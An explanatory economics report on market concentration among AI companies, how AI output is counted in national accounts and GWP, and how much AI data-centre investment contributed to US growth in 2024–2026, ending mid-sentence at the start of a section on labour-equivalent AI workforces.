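American law also has a threshold that applies to all industries and is tied to national output. Companies must notify the government of most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million. The FTC adjusts this threshold each year as gross national product changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). The adjustment keeps it at about 0.0004% of American GDP, but passing it leads only to a review.

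None of these laws stops a company from growing by selling more. The cut-offs were also designed for national economies, and no authority applies one to the world.

### Why AI companies may become fewer

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give several reasons why the market for the most advanced models might end up with very few sellers. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while each further use costs little, so a company with more customers spends less per customer. Spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled each year. If that cost grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer companies. One model can also write code, check documents and plan holidays, so its owner can spread the cost over many industries.

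A leading company may also extend its lead, because it can use its better models to develop the next ones faster than its rivals can, and because customers often stay with a product out of habit. Korinek and Vipra also worry that companies that combine models with chips, cloud computing or office software could deny rivals something essential. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which would make that market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index at least 9,604.

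However, the forces that made online platforms into monopolies are weaker in the AI market. A person gains little when somebody else joins ChatGPT, whereas a social network is useless without other people. Both the market and the cost of competing in it are growing. The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, from September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as far ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 companies or laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. *AI monopolies*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of the earlier work, warned that one or two providers might control much of the whole economy. The 2024 version leaves open whether that will happen.

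A company's sales as a share of gross world product (GWP) equal its market share multiplied by the market's size as a share of GWP, so even a monopoly's share of GWP depends on the size of its market. A company with 90% of a market worth 1% of GWP has sales of 0.9% of GWP, while a company with only 20% of a market worth 30% of GWP has sales of 6%.

By the estimates Korinek and Vipra use, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI models at the end of 2023, Microsoft had 30%, and Google had 7%. Those shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,470. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft as one company, because Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and sold products built on its models, would give 4,810. Either figure indicates a highly concentrated market, but the whole market was worth only $3 billion in a world economy of about $100 trillion.

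OpenAI's 39% was therefore about $1.2 billion, or 0.001% of GWP. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken it on sales, but OpenAI's annualised sales were about 0.03% of GWP, more than 25 times its earlier share. The comparison is rough, because estimates of spending on models and company revenue don't cover quite the same things. Still, OpenAI's share of the world economy grew greatly while it was losing its dominance of the market.

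Korinek and Vipra also consider AI that could do any cognitive work and, with suitable machines, any physical work. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and a company's share of that market would be much closer to its share of world output.

### Whether competition law is enough

There is a good case that measuring shares of individual markets is enough to detect dangerous concentration. A company needs customers in each market where it sells, and if they can leave, its size elsewhere doesn't let it dictate to them. Competition also passes gains on to customers through lower prices. And a company whose AI ran a tenth of the economy would probably have to dominate the supply of advanced models, or of the chips behind them, and regulators already watch those markets. Korinek and Vipra suggest scrutinising exclusive cloud contracts as well as mergers, and requiring providers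 to serve customers on equal terms, as many electricity companies must.

Antitrust law works best against a company that sells its AI to others. If a company kept its strongest model for itself and used it to run factories, shops and law firms, it would have no share of the market for models. It could take 10% of each industry by charging less, without merging with anyone. American law generally doesn't punish a company for winning customers with a better product, even if it becomes a monopoly.

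Regulators might also move too slowly. Korinek and Vipra point out that the European Union's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on large platforms only after they have met its criteria for three years. If Anthropic kept growing for three years at its rate from the third quarter of 2026, it would become about 100 times as large.

Competition policy can also achieve its aims and still leave enormous companies. If ten AI companies each produced a tenth of GWP, their customers would have plenty of choice, but a government that depended on one of them for jobs and tax would find it hard to refuse its demands. Competition would limit the company's prices but not its spending on lobbying. Adding competitors might not be safe either. Korinek and Vipra warn that rivals may cut corners on safety to get ahead, and that governments might one day have to accept less competition to avoid greater harm.

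South Korea's regulator shows how the two approaches can work together. In August 2026 it announced plans to force companies to sell shares or businesses in exceptional cases of monopoly abuse or collusion, according to MLex's *South Korean antitrust regulator to target entrenched monopolies in H2 2026* (2026). By contrast, the duties on the 47 largest groups apply because of their size alone, even if every market they sell in is competitive.

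## Which output counts as produced by AI, and whose it is

Measuring a company against GWP avoids the need to define a market, but it is hard to determine what counts as the company's output. When a firm uses AI to make something, an analyst has to decide how much of the result to credit to the AI, and how much of that share to credit to the AI's supplier.

### One sale, several answers

In a simplified example, a translation firm sells a service for $100. It pays an AI provider $10 for access to a model, and the provider pays a cloud company $6 to rent the computers that run it. The translation firm buys nothing else, and the cloud company's only purchase is $1 of electricity.

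The provider has revenue of $10 and value added of $4, and its model helped to make $100 of output, 25 times its value added. The translation firm adds $90 of value, the cloud company $5 and the electricity supplier $1. With the provider's $4, these add up to the $100 that the final customer paid.

Official statisticians use the same method. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), by economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, describes a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a program for $100. The AI company has $25 of value added, because it buys nothing in the example, and the designer has $75. The $25 leaves out any gain in the designer's productivity from using the tool. That gain is part of the designer's profits, where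 statisticians can't separate it from everything else.

Now suppose the AI provider buys a data centre instead of renting. It pays the $1 electricity bill itself and keeps the $5 that used to go to the cloud company, so its value added rises from $4 to $9. The model, the price and the customers stay the same. The provider has to spend part of the extra $5 replacing its computers as they wear out, but GDP counts value added before subtracting wear.

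The provider's share also depends on its prices. If the translation firm could no longer work without this particular model, the provider might raise its charge from $10 to $40. The customer would still pay $100 for the same translation, but most of the $30 the firm lost would count as the provider's value added.

| | Provider rents computers | Provider owns them | Provider owns them and charges $40 |
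|---|---|---|---|
| Output the model helped to make | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Provider's revenue | $10 | $10 | $40 |
| Provider's value added | $4 | $9 | $39 |
| Cloud company's value added | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Electricity supplier's value added | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Translation firm's value added | $90 | $90 | $60 |

The provider might be able to raise its value added without buying the data centre or moving any computers, by changing its rental contract so that it counts as the servers' owner. Countries calculate GDP by an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which the United Nations revised in 2025. Under the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the rulebook's new chapter, a company that rents a server for its sole use on a long contract counts as the owner if it bears the operating risk.

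This affects comparisons between real companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on rented computing, whereas Google has its own data centres, so Google should have more value added for each dollar of AI sales. Outsiders can't check this, because large companies such as Google and Meta don't publish the revenue and profit of their AI research units, as Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

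Another approach is to estimate how much output would be lost without the AI. If the translation firm could sell only $70 of work without any AI, and $98 with a rival's model, then AI in general accounts for $30 of its $100 of output and this provider for $2. The second figure is a starting point for measuring dependence on a provider, which needs its own treatment. Neither figure can serve as a share of output, because contributions measured this way don't necessarily sum to the total. Without its translators the firm would sell nothing, so they account for the full $100, and the translators and the AI together account for $130 of a $100 sale.

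### Ranking companies against countries

The popular claim that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies are corporations comes from a list that Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh compiled in 2000 by comparing companies' sales with countries' GDP. In the translation example, that is like comparing the provider's $10 with a country's value added.

In *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (2002), De Grauwe and Camerman redid the ranking with value added, which they calculated as a company's wages plus depreciation and pre-tax profit. General Motors had sales of $184.6 billion in 2000 but value added of only $42.2 billion. Value added averaged about 25% of sales for five of the ten largest corporations and 35% for service companies. On this basis, 37 corporations made the top 100, and only Walmart (44th) and Exxon (48th) made the top 50. The 50 largest companies together produced 4.5%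 as much as the 50 largest countries.

Even 37 is probably too many. Most companies didn't publish enough data, so De Grauwe and Camerman estimated their value added by multiplying their sales by the average ratio of value added to sales in industry or services. For Walmart they used the services average of 35%, which is probably too high for a discount retailer. At 25%, its value added would have been about $48 billion and it would have ranked 50th. They also used 35% for Japanese trading houses such as Mitsubishi and Mitsui, which earn thin margins on enormous volumes of goods, and this put them above Nigeria and Morocco. The economist John Quiggin accepted the correction in principle in *Factoid watch* (2003) but was surprised that value added was as low as a quarter of sales at big companies like General Motors.

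The method needs adjusting for AI companies. Adding up Anthropic's wages, depreciation and reported profit for the first half of 2026 would probably give a large negative total because of the accounting charge on its convertible bonds. National accountants would leave out that charge, which has nothing to do with production, and start from the much smaller operating loss.

De Grauwe and Camerman warn that size and power are only loosely related. They tried to judge power by how long companies stayed at the top. Only about half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 were still on the list in 2000, which they took as a sign that corporate power doesn't last. This is somewhat reassuring about companies in general, but it is weak evidence about a company whose products help it stay ahead, as Korinek and Vipra fear the best AI models might.

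### What national accounts record

AI appears in GDP under many headings, several of which Carpinelli and colleagues trace. When a foreign firm uses a data centre in the United States, that counts as an American export. A ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption when a person buys it for themselves. When an employer buys it for staff, it is an intermediate input, which a business uses up in making other goods or services, and GDP includes it only as part of the price of what the staff produce. If employers took over paying for a million people's subscriptions, recorded consumption of AI would fall even though nobody used it less.

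Companies also make software for themselves. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telecommunications company that spends $50 on AI research and another $50 turning it into a customer-service program. It sells neither, but the accounts record $100 of investment and $100 of value added.

AI companies produce assets for their own use on a large scale when they train models. Suppose a company spends $7 billion on rented computing and $3 billion on wages to build a model, and has no sales yet. Subtracting its purchases from its sales would give value added of minus $7 billion. National accountants count the model as $10 billion of output, so the company's value added is $3 billion. For the same reason, subtracting Anthropic's computing bill from its sales would understate what it produces.

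Because assets are valued at cost, though, a model that transforms an industry enters the accounts at the same value as a useless one that cost as much to train. A company that uses AI to write its in-house software at half the usual cost records half as much investment for the same software. When a company uses its own model to answer customers or plan deliveries, the accounts may show higher profits without identifying AI as the cause.

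The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts should make AI somewhat easier to see in economic statistics. The UN Economic and Social Council welcomed it in June 2025 as an update for globalisation and digitalisation (*System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). Under the draft chapter, data that a company uses for more than a year counts as an investment, usually valued at what it cost to collect. AI counts as a special type of software, and the chapter encourages countries to publish a separate figure for it. A robot with AI built in still counts as equipment, and a program's improvement through use doesn't count as investment.

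*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) lists several remaining gaps, including quality improvements, changes in how businesses organise work, and inputs that cross borders. These inputs are a bigger problem for national figures than for GWP, because one country's imports are another's exports and cancel out in the world total.

As of February 2026, the United States had no separate line for AI in its national accounts, according to Highfill and Samuels (2026) in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) could build a satellite account, which pulls together activity scattered across industries. It already has one for the digital economy, which came to 10% of American GDP in 2022. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Trump administration has asked the BEA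 and two other statistical agencies to study AI's effects on workers. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that combines surveys with usage data from AI providers. It would track how much each industry and region uses AI, but not whose AI they use.

Outside government, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) estimates the output of the American AI sector by treating it as a separate economy that trades with the human one. Its exports are the answers it sells to people and businesses, its imports include electricity, and training a model counts as investment. The paper puts this "AI GDP" at about $250 billion for 2025, or about 0.2% of GWP. It doesn't divide this total among companies, and the estimate depends on strong assumptions, such as an even split of computing between training models and running them. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute,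 though he did this research in other posts.

### Services people don't pay for

GDP values what people buy at the price they pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of "Free" AI Services on Growth and Productivity* explains how BEA economists have tried treating free content as barter, in which a company provides a free service in return for something such as the user's attention to advertisements. Counting free content this way would have raised American growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. The economists think AI probably explains the increase. The larger figure also covers free entertainment and other online content, so AI is unlikely to account for much more than the difference of 0.13 points.

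*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $30 for a subscription that costs $20, the surplus is $10. The researchers asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

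They then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the probability of accepting an offer of *p* dollars is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *b* ln *p*)). Half of users accept when *p* = e^(−*a*/*b*), which is the median valuation. The mean is the area, from $0 to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each amount. In March 2026 the median was about $11 a month. The mean was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority of users valued the tools far more than the rest.

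The total annual value is the mean monthly value per user times the number of users times 12. With 115.3 million American users, it is $172 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025, so American users alone gained about 12 times what all consumers paid. *What is generative AI worth?*, a page by Nguyen that updates the estimate, gives $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

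These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people may value a tool differently when real money is at stake. The $500 cap pushes the estimate down, since 12% of users refused even that. The estimate could also be too high, because nearly half of the users also used AI for work. Some of what they would miss is probably help with earning a wage, and GDP already counts wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out AI's harms, such as people losing skills.

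Consumer surplus isn't output, so the $183 billion can't be added to anyone's share of GWP. It also can't be divided among the providers, because the question was about losing every AI tool at once. The average user had 2.6 tools, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take as a hint that one can largely replace another. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude users also didn't differ significantly in how much they valued AI. Many users might therefore lose very little if a single provider disappeared.

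### Estimating AI's effect on the whole economy

Economists estimating how much AI adds to output often start from Hulten's theorem, which relates a productivity gain in one part of an economy to the gain in the whole. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same labour and capital, which economists call a 0.2% rise in total factor productivity.

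For AI, the calculation has four parts, which *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, sets out as a product:

gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where it pays to use it × labour's share of costs × saving per task

In round numbers, AI might be able to do tasks that earn 20% of wages and be worth using for a quarter of them. If wages are half of all costs and AI cuts the labour cost of each task by a quarter, total costs fall by 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6%.

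Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the same kind of calculation with published estimates of what AI can do and how much it saves. He found a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. If it applied to the whole world, the ten-year gain would be worth about $845 billion at today's GWP. Korinek and Vipra compare this with forecasts by investment banks and consultancies that AI might underpin 7% to 10% of world GDP within a decade, which would be $9 trillion to $12.8 trillion. These forecasts date from 2023 and 2024 and don't measure quite the same thing as Acemoglu's estimate, but they are more than ten times as large.

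Much of the gap depends on what AI will be able to do. If it could do 60% of tasks instead of 20%, and were worth using in half of them, the round-number calculation would give 3.75%. That is six times as much, with the same saving per task.

Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the most important effects come through other channels, such as faster research. If AI let more fields make discoveries with computing power, it might double the rate of productivity growth, and a calculation of savings on existing tasks would miss this. The objection is serious because a gain that recurs every year soon outweighs a one-off saving. But the doubling is a claim about what AI could do to research, while economists can at least check the formula's inputs.

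The gain in output is also much smaller than the amount of work AI does. In the first round-number example, AI does tasks that earned 5% of wages, equal to 2.5% of all costs, but adds only 0.6% to output, because most of the work would have been done without it. Someone worried about concentration would care about both figures, but they would be the same whether one company supplied all the AI or 50 companies did.

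### Cheap output and shrinking shares

Hulten's theorem works best for small changes. A large fall in the price of something changes how much of it people buy and what share of their money they spend on it. American farms, for example, grow far more food than they did a century ago, but their share of GDP has fallen to about 1%. Food became cheap, and people who already had enough of it spent their extra income on other things.

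AI could go the same way. Suppose an economy spends $20 of every $100 on tasks that AI takes over. The price of those tasks falls by 90% and people buy twice as much of them, so spending on them drops to $4. If total spending stays at $100, their share of GDP falls from 20% to 4%, although AI does twice as much of this work as people did. At the old prices, AI's output would be worth $40 and everything else $96, so its share would be 29%. An AI company supplying all of that output would exceed a threshold of 10% of GWP at the old prices but not at the new ones.

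Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that Americans' spending on AI computing rose 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, while the price of a given quality of AI output fell by about 94% a year. For the same amount of text, the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance fell 35-fold a year. But models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of a comparable answer fell only 16-fold, which is the 94% fall.

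The quality-adjusted amount of AI output people used therefore rose about 39-fold in the year (2.42 × 16). It had to rise 16-fold to keep spending level. Had it risen only tenfold, spending would have fallen by nearly 40%, and AI would have looked like a shrinking industry even though people were using far more of it.

Statistical agencies would struggle to accept a 94% fall in price, since they treat declines of 20% to 30% a year as outliers in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors. Korinek and McKelvey accept that their figure may be too large if doing better on tests doesn't make a model proportionally more useful. They also had to assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly constant. Even a much smaller fall would make AI's share of spending a poor guide to how much work it does.

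The two can move together again if prices stop falling, which Korinek and McKelvey think might happen once AI is useful across most of the economy. Growth in the quantity of AI output would then feed more directly into GDP. A monopoly could also increase its own share by raising its price. In the translation example, this raised the provider's value added from $9 to $39, although its model did no more work.

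## AI data-centre investment and economic growth from 2024 to 2026

AI companies' sales are tiny relative to the American economy, but they spend heavily on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which already surpasses the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Politicians and journalists often make claims about how much of America's economic growth comes from this spending, ranging from almost none to almost all.

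### Size, contribution and fraction

Investment's share of GDP is the amount invested in a given year as a percentage of that year's GDP. Its contribution to growth, in percentage points, is its increase from the previous year as a percentage of the previous year's GDP. Its fraction of growth is that contribution divided by the economy's growth rate.

The same increase in data-centre spending can account for very different shares of economic growth, depending on how the rest of the economy performs. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, and companies raise their spending on data centres from $500 billion to $800 billion, a little over 2.5% of GDP. The extra $300 billion adds 1 percentage point to growth, provided that everything the companies bought was made domestically. Data centres then account for a quarter of growth if the economy grows by 4%, all of it if the economy grows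 by 1%, and 10 times the total if it grows by 0.1%. If other industries shrink so much that GDP falls by 0.5%, the share is minus 200%, which is not a meaningful figure.

If they spend another $800 billion the year after, the share of GDP hardly changes, but the contribution to growth drops to zero.

Journalists sometimes confuse AI's share of GDP with its share of GDP growth. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reported that Federal Reserve researchers had put AI-related spending at roughly 20% of American GDP over the preceding year. That would be about $6.5 trillion, nearly eight times Furman's total. The researchers' figure was almost certainly 20% of GDP growth.

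### Subtracting imports

Statisticians calculate GDP from spending by adding up everything spent in the economy and subtracting imports, because some of the money went on goods made abroad. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. American GDP includes mostly the $500 difference.

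If $180 billion of the extra $300 billion in the $30 trillion economy goes on imported equipment, that part raises investment and imports equally, so it adds nothing to GDP. The remaining $120 billion adds 0.4 percentage points to growth instead of 1.

Buying a foreign chip leaves GDP roughly unchanged, because the calculation subtracts the import but also counts the chip as investment, or as inventory if it is still in a warehouse. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026. The Russian newspaper concludes that investment in AI is holding the economy back, which misreads the subtraction as a loss.

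American data centres rely heavily on imports. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and 10% of spending on construction, or 75% overall. Based on trade data, he thinks the true share could be higher.

### The estimates by quarter

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI. The closest official figures are those for computers, and they don't show data centres driving growth in 2024. According to *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2025), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, everything except final sales of computers contributed 3.6 percentage points to growth in the second quarter of 2024, 3.4 in the third and 1.7 in the fourth. These figures are annual rates, meaning how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. Furman finds that data-centre spending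 rose above its earlier trend only from the middle of 2024.

Better estimates exist for 2025 and 2026. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up the contributions of software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The table compares their figures for two quarters, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), with the official series for computers alone, from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026).

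| Quarter | US growth, annual rate | AI-related investment before imports (points) | After imports (points) | Computers alone, after imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 4.0% | – | – | 0.28 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% (January 2026 figure) | 0.48 | – | 0.35 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% (August 2026 figure) | 1.18 | 0.73 | −0.09 |
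| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | – | – | 0.37 |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3% | – | about 0 | – |

The growth rates come from *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), except for two older ones, which come from the BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) and *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

The figure of 0.48 percentage points for the third quarter of 2025 comes from *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), as reported in an unsigned briefing by Peerlabs (2026). Mugglehead, a news site, instead reported that the St. Louis Fed had found AI-related investment to be 39% of growth in that quarter. The economy grew by 4.4%, so 39% would be 1.7 points, more than three times as much. The 39% probably refers to the first three quarters of 2025 together.

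Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Spending on computers was still growing quickly, at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first official estimate, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Chinn's figures may slightly understate the net effect, because companies may have stored some of the imported equipment, which would count as inventories rather than investment. Inventories added 1.64 percentage points to growth in the quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026).

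AI's share of economic growth can change greatly when growth estimates are revised, as they were for the fourth quarter of 2025. BEA (2026) first put growth at 1.4% and cut this to 0.7% a month later. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) lowered it to 0.5%, and the estimate is now 0.2%. AI-related investment added 0.75 points before imports were subtracted, which is 54%, 107%, 150% or 375% of growth, depending on the estimate. The 0.14 points left after imports are 10%, 20%, 28% or 70%. These percentages hold AI's contribution fixed, although revisions change that too. For the first quarter of 2026, the Fed economists' method first gave 0.63 points out of 1.6%, according to Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, and later 0.73 points out of 2.1%.

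### Why economists disagree

Furman produced one of the highest figures and one of the lowest, but they measure different things. In 2025 he calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. In November 2026 he estimated that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, which works out at less than 0.15 points a year since mid-2024.

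| Estimate | Period | Result | Imports | Software | Spending that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 calculation | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | Not subtracted | Included | Not removed |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 and Q1 2026 | 0.14 and 0.73 points | Subtracted, at a reduced weight | All included | Not removed |
| Knightley | Year to Q2 2026 | 36% of growth | Subtracted, after adjusting for chip prices | All included | Reduced slightly, by judgement |
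| Furman | Mid-2024 to Q3 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher | Subtracted | Excluded | Removed, using the 2015–2022 trend |

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth depend heavily on how much software they include. After subtracting imports, computers took 0.09 points off growth in the first quarter of 2026, so nearly all of the 0.73 points must have come from software, buildings and power. American firms write most of their software in the United States, so there are few imports to subtract. But the software category also includes payroll systems and video games, and companies were buying more software every year long before ChatGPT. Counting all software as AI investment almost certainly gives too high a figure, but excluding all of it gives a figure that is too low.

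Economists also subtract imports in different ways. Households buy some imported computers, such as laptops, so Soto and colleagues multiply the import share by capital goods' share of combined capital and consumer goods imports. If a country imported $600 billion of capital goods and $400 billion of consumer goods, they would subtract 60% of its computer imports. This fraction is based on all capital and consumer goods, and businesses now probably buy a larger share of imported computers than that, so the method may subtract too little.

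On the broadest measure in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, AI accounted for 50% of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. The share falls to 44% if only computers and software are counted, and to 36% after subtracting imports. The deduction for imports is small partly because Knightley first removes the effect of rising chip prices. He suspects that 36% is still somewhat too high and settles on about a third.

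Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added 1.3 percentage points to U.S. growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). This is the most quoted recent figure, and it is probably too high. Freedom Bunker used it to claim that AI "powers 65%" of American growth, while acknowledging that Slok hadn't subtracted imports. At the third quarter's growth rate of 4.3%, the same 1.3 points would be 30% of growth.

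At the low end, Goldman Sachs believed that AI had added basically nothing to American growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. CBS News reported that the consultancy Capital Economics put AI's contribution at 0.3 percentage points and expected about the same in 2026.

Adding up contributions also misses investment that the boom may have displaced. By Furman's count, private investment in everything other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. High interest rates explain some of the fall, and the boom may have helped to keep rates high. To account for this, Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, in which extra demand leads the central bank to raise rates, which discourages house building and other investment. He warns that one model isn't definitive.

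### The companies behind the spending

Capital Economics estimated that the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, would spend about $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and $1 trillion in 2027, CBS News reported. The 2026 total is about 0.6% of gross world product.

Soto and colleagues identify Amazon as consistently the largest spender. If those four companies accounted for the whole $800 billion, Amazon's share would be at least a quarter, or $200 billion. A company's total is a poor guide to its AI spending, though. Amazon also builds warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Companies also increasingly lease data centres that somebody else paid to build, and that spending doesn't appear in their totals.

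The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) examined what listed American companies said about AI when they reported their earnings. All of the growth in capital spending and research funding in 2025 came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. A few boards therefore decide how fast this spending grows.

None of the four companies could reduce GDP much just by cutting its own budget. If Amazon were investing $200 billion a year, all of it in the United States, and halved that amount, $75 billion of the $100 billion cut would have been spent on imports, at Furman's import share. GDP would directly lose the other $25 billion, less than 0.1%. If all four companies halved a combined budget of $800 billion, the direct loss would be about 0.3%.

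The stock market is a greater risk. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT appeared, and shareholders spend some of their gains. Furman estimates that the buildout and the share prices together have raised GDP by about 0.6%. In his model, a reversal of both would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, far short of a recession. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics is more worried, and told CBS News that a 20% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would turn a half-point boost to growth into a half-point drag.

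### Whether governments are bound by it

Amodei's claim that data-centre growth ties the government to the technology companies doesn't depend on AI already being productive. He says in a footnote that he doesn't think AI's productivity explains much of the growth so far. Companies are building because they expect AI to be valuable later.

President Trump has used growth as an argument against regulation. In November 2025 he wrote that AI investment was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that overregulation by the states was threatening "this Growth Engine". He wanted a single federal standard instead, Gizmodo reported. He doesn't seem to have subtracted imports, but a president who believes the higher figures may feel as dependent on AI investment as he would if they were true.

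Trump's tariff policy is better evidence, because he gave up a lot of revenue to protect the buildout. He raised tariffs on most goods in 2025 but exempted AI equipment in the middle of the year, and it has entered almost tariff-free, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade. Research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, reported by Axios, found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

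But he had other reasons to support it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* presents investment and deregulation as ways for the United States to win a race against other countries. An administration that believed this would probably have helped AI companies even if data centres had added nothing to GDP. The two motives can't be told apart by timing, because the spending and the rivalry with China grew together.

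Other parts of government have acted against the industry's interests. The Federal Reserve has been raising interest rates during the boom, and most economists expect two or three more rises over the next four months, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance. California and New York have passed AI safety laws. Trump has not protected the industry from every tariff either. A 15% duty on polysilicon products, including solar cells that can power data centres, was due to start on 4 December 2026.

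Voters can also weaken the tie. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and investors told CBS News they expected the result to slow data-centre building and make it more expensive. Analysts didn't expect it to stop, partly because politicians who oppose data centres disagree about whether to impose a moratorium or modest limits.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, doesn't fit well with his view that the tie between AI companies and the government keeps companies from criticising the government. He says Anthropic has publicly opposed some of the administration's policies and its valuation still rose more than sixfold in a year. But one company's success doesn't show that criticism is safe for every company, and Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as independent.

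The evidence supports a weaker claim than Amodei's. Growth gives AI companies a good argument with a government that already wants to help them, but it hasn't constrained the central bank, the states or Congress. Forecasters expect AI spending to rise more slowly in 2027 and American growth to fall from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5%. If the companies keep their tariff exemption and light regulation as their contribution to growth shrinks, growth was probably not the main reason they got them.

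### Growth and control over output

The fact that a company's spending accounts for a large fraction of growth is weak evidence that the company controls output. When Amazon pays for a data centre, the money becomes value added by chipmakers in Taiwan, builders, electricians and equipment suppliers. Amazon can stop buying from them, but it doesn't direct what they make for other customers. Even if data centres accounted for all of the 2.6% growth forecast for the United States in 2026, that would be about $850 billion of new output, or 0.7% of GWP, spread across thousands of firms.

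The fraction can also rise without the AI companies doing anything, for example if house building goes into recession. And it can fall while their position gets stronger. If they spent $1 trillion on data centres in 2027 and the same in 2028, that spending would add nothing to growth in 2028. But by the end of that year, the companies would have $2 trillion worth of additional buildings and computers, minus depreciation, and could decide who used them.

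## Counting an AI workforce in human workers

Some researchers convert a company's computing capacity into a labour-equivalent AI workforce, the number of human workers needed to do the work its AI systems do. This number can run into the millions for a company whose sales are far below 1% of GWP, so anyone who uses it as a warning sign will worry much sooner than someone watching revenue.

### The basic calculation

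The count depends on how much computing the entity has, how much of it an hour of human work requires, and how often the AI succeeds:

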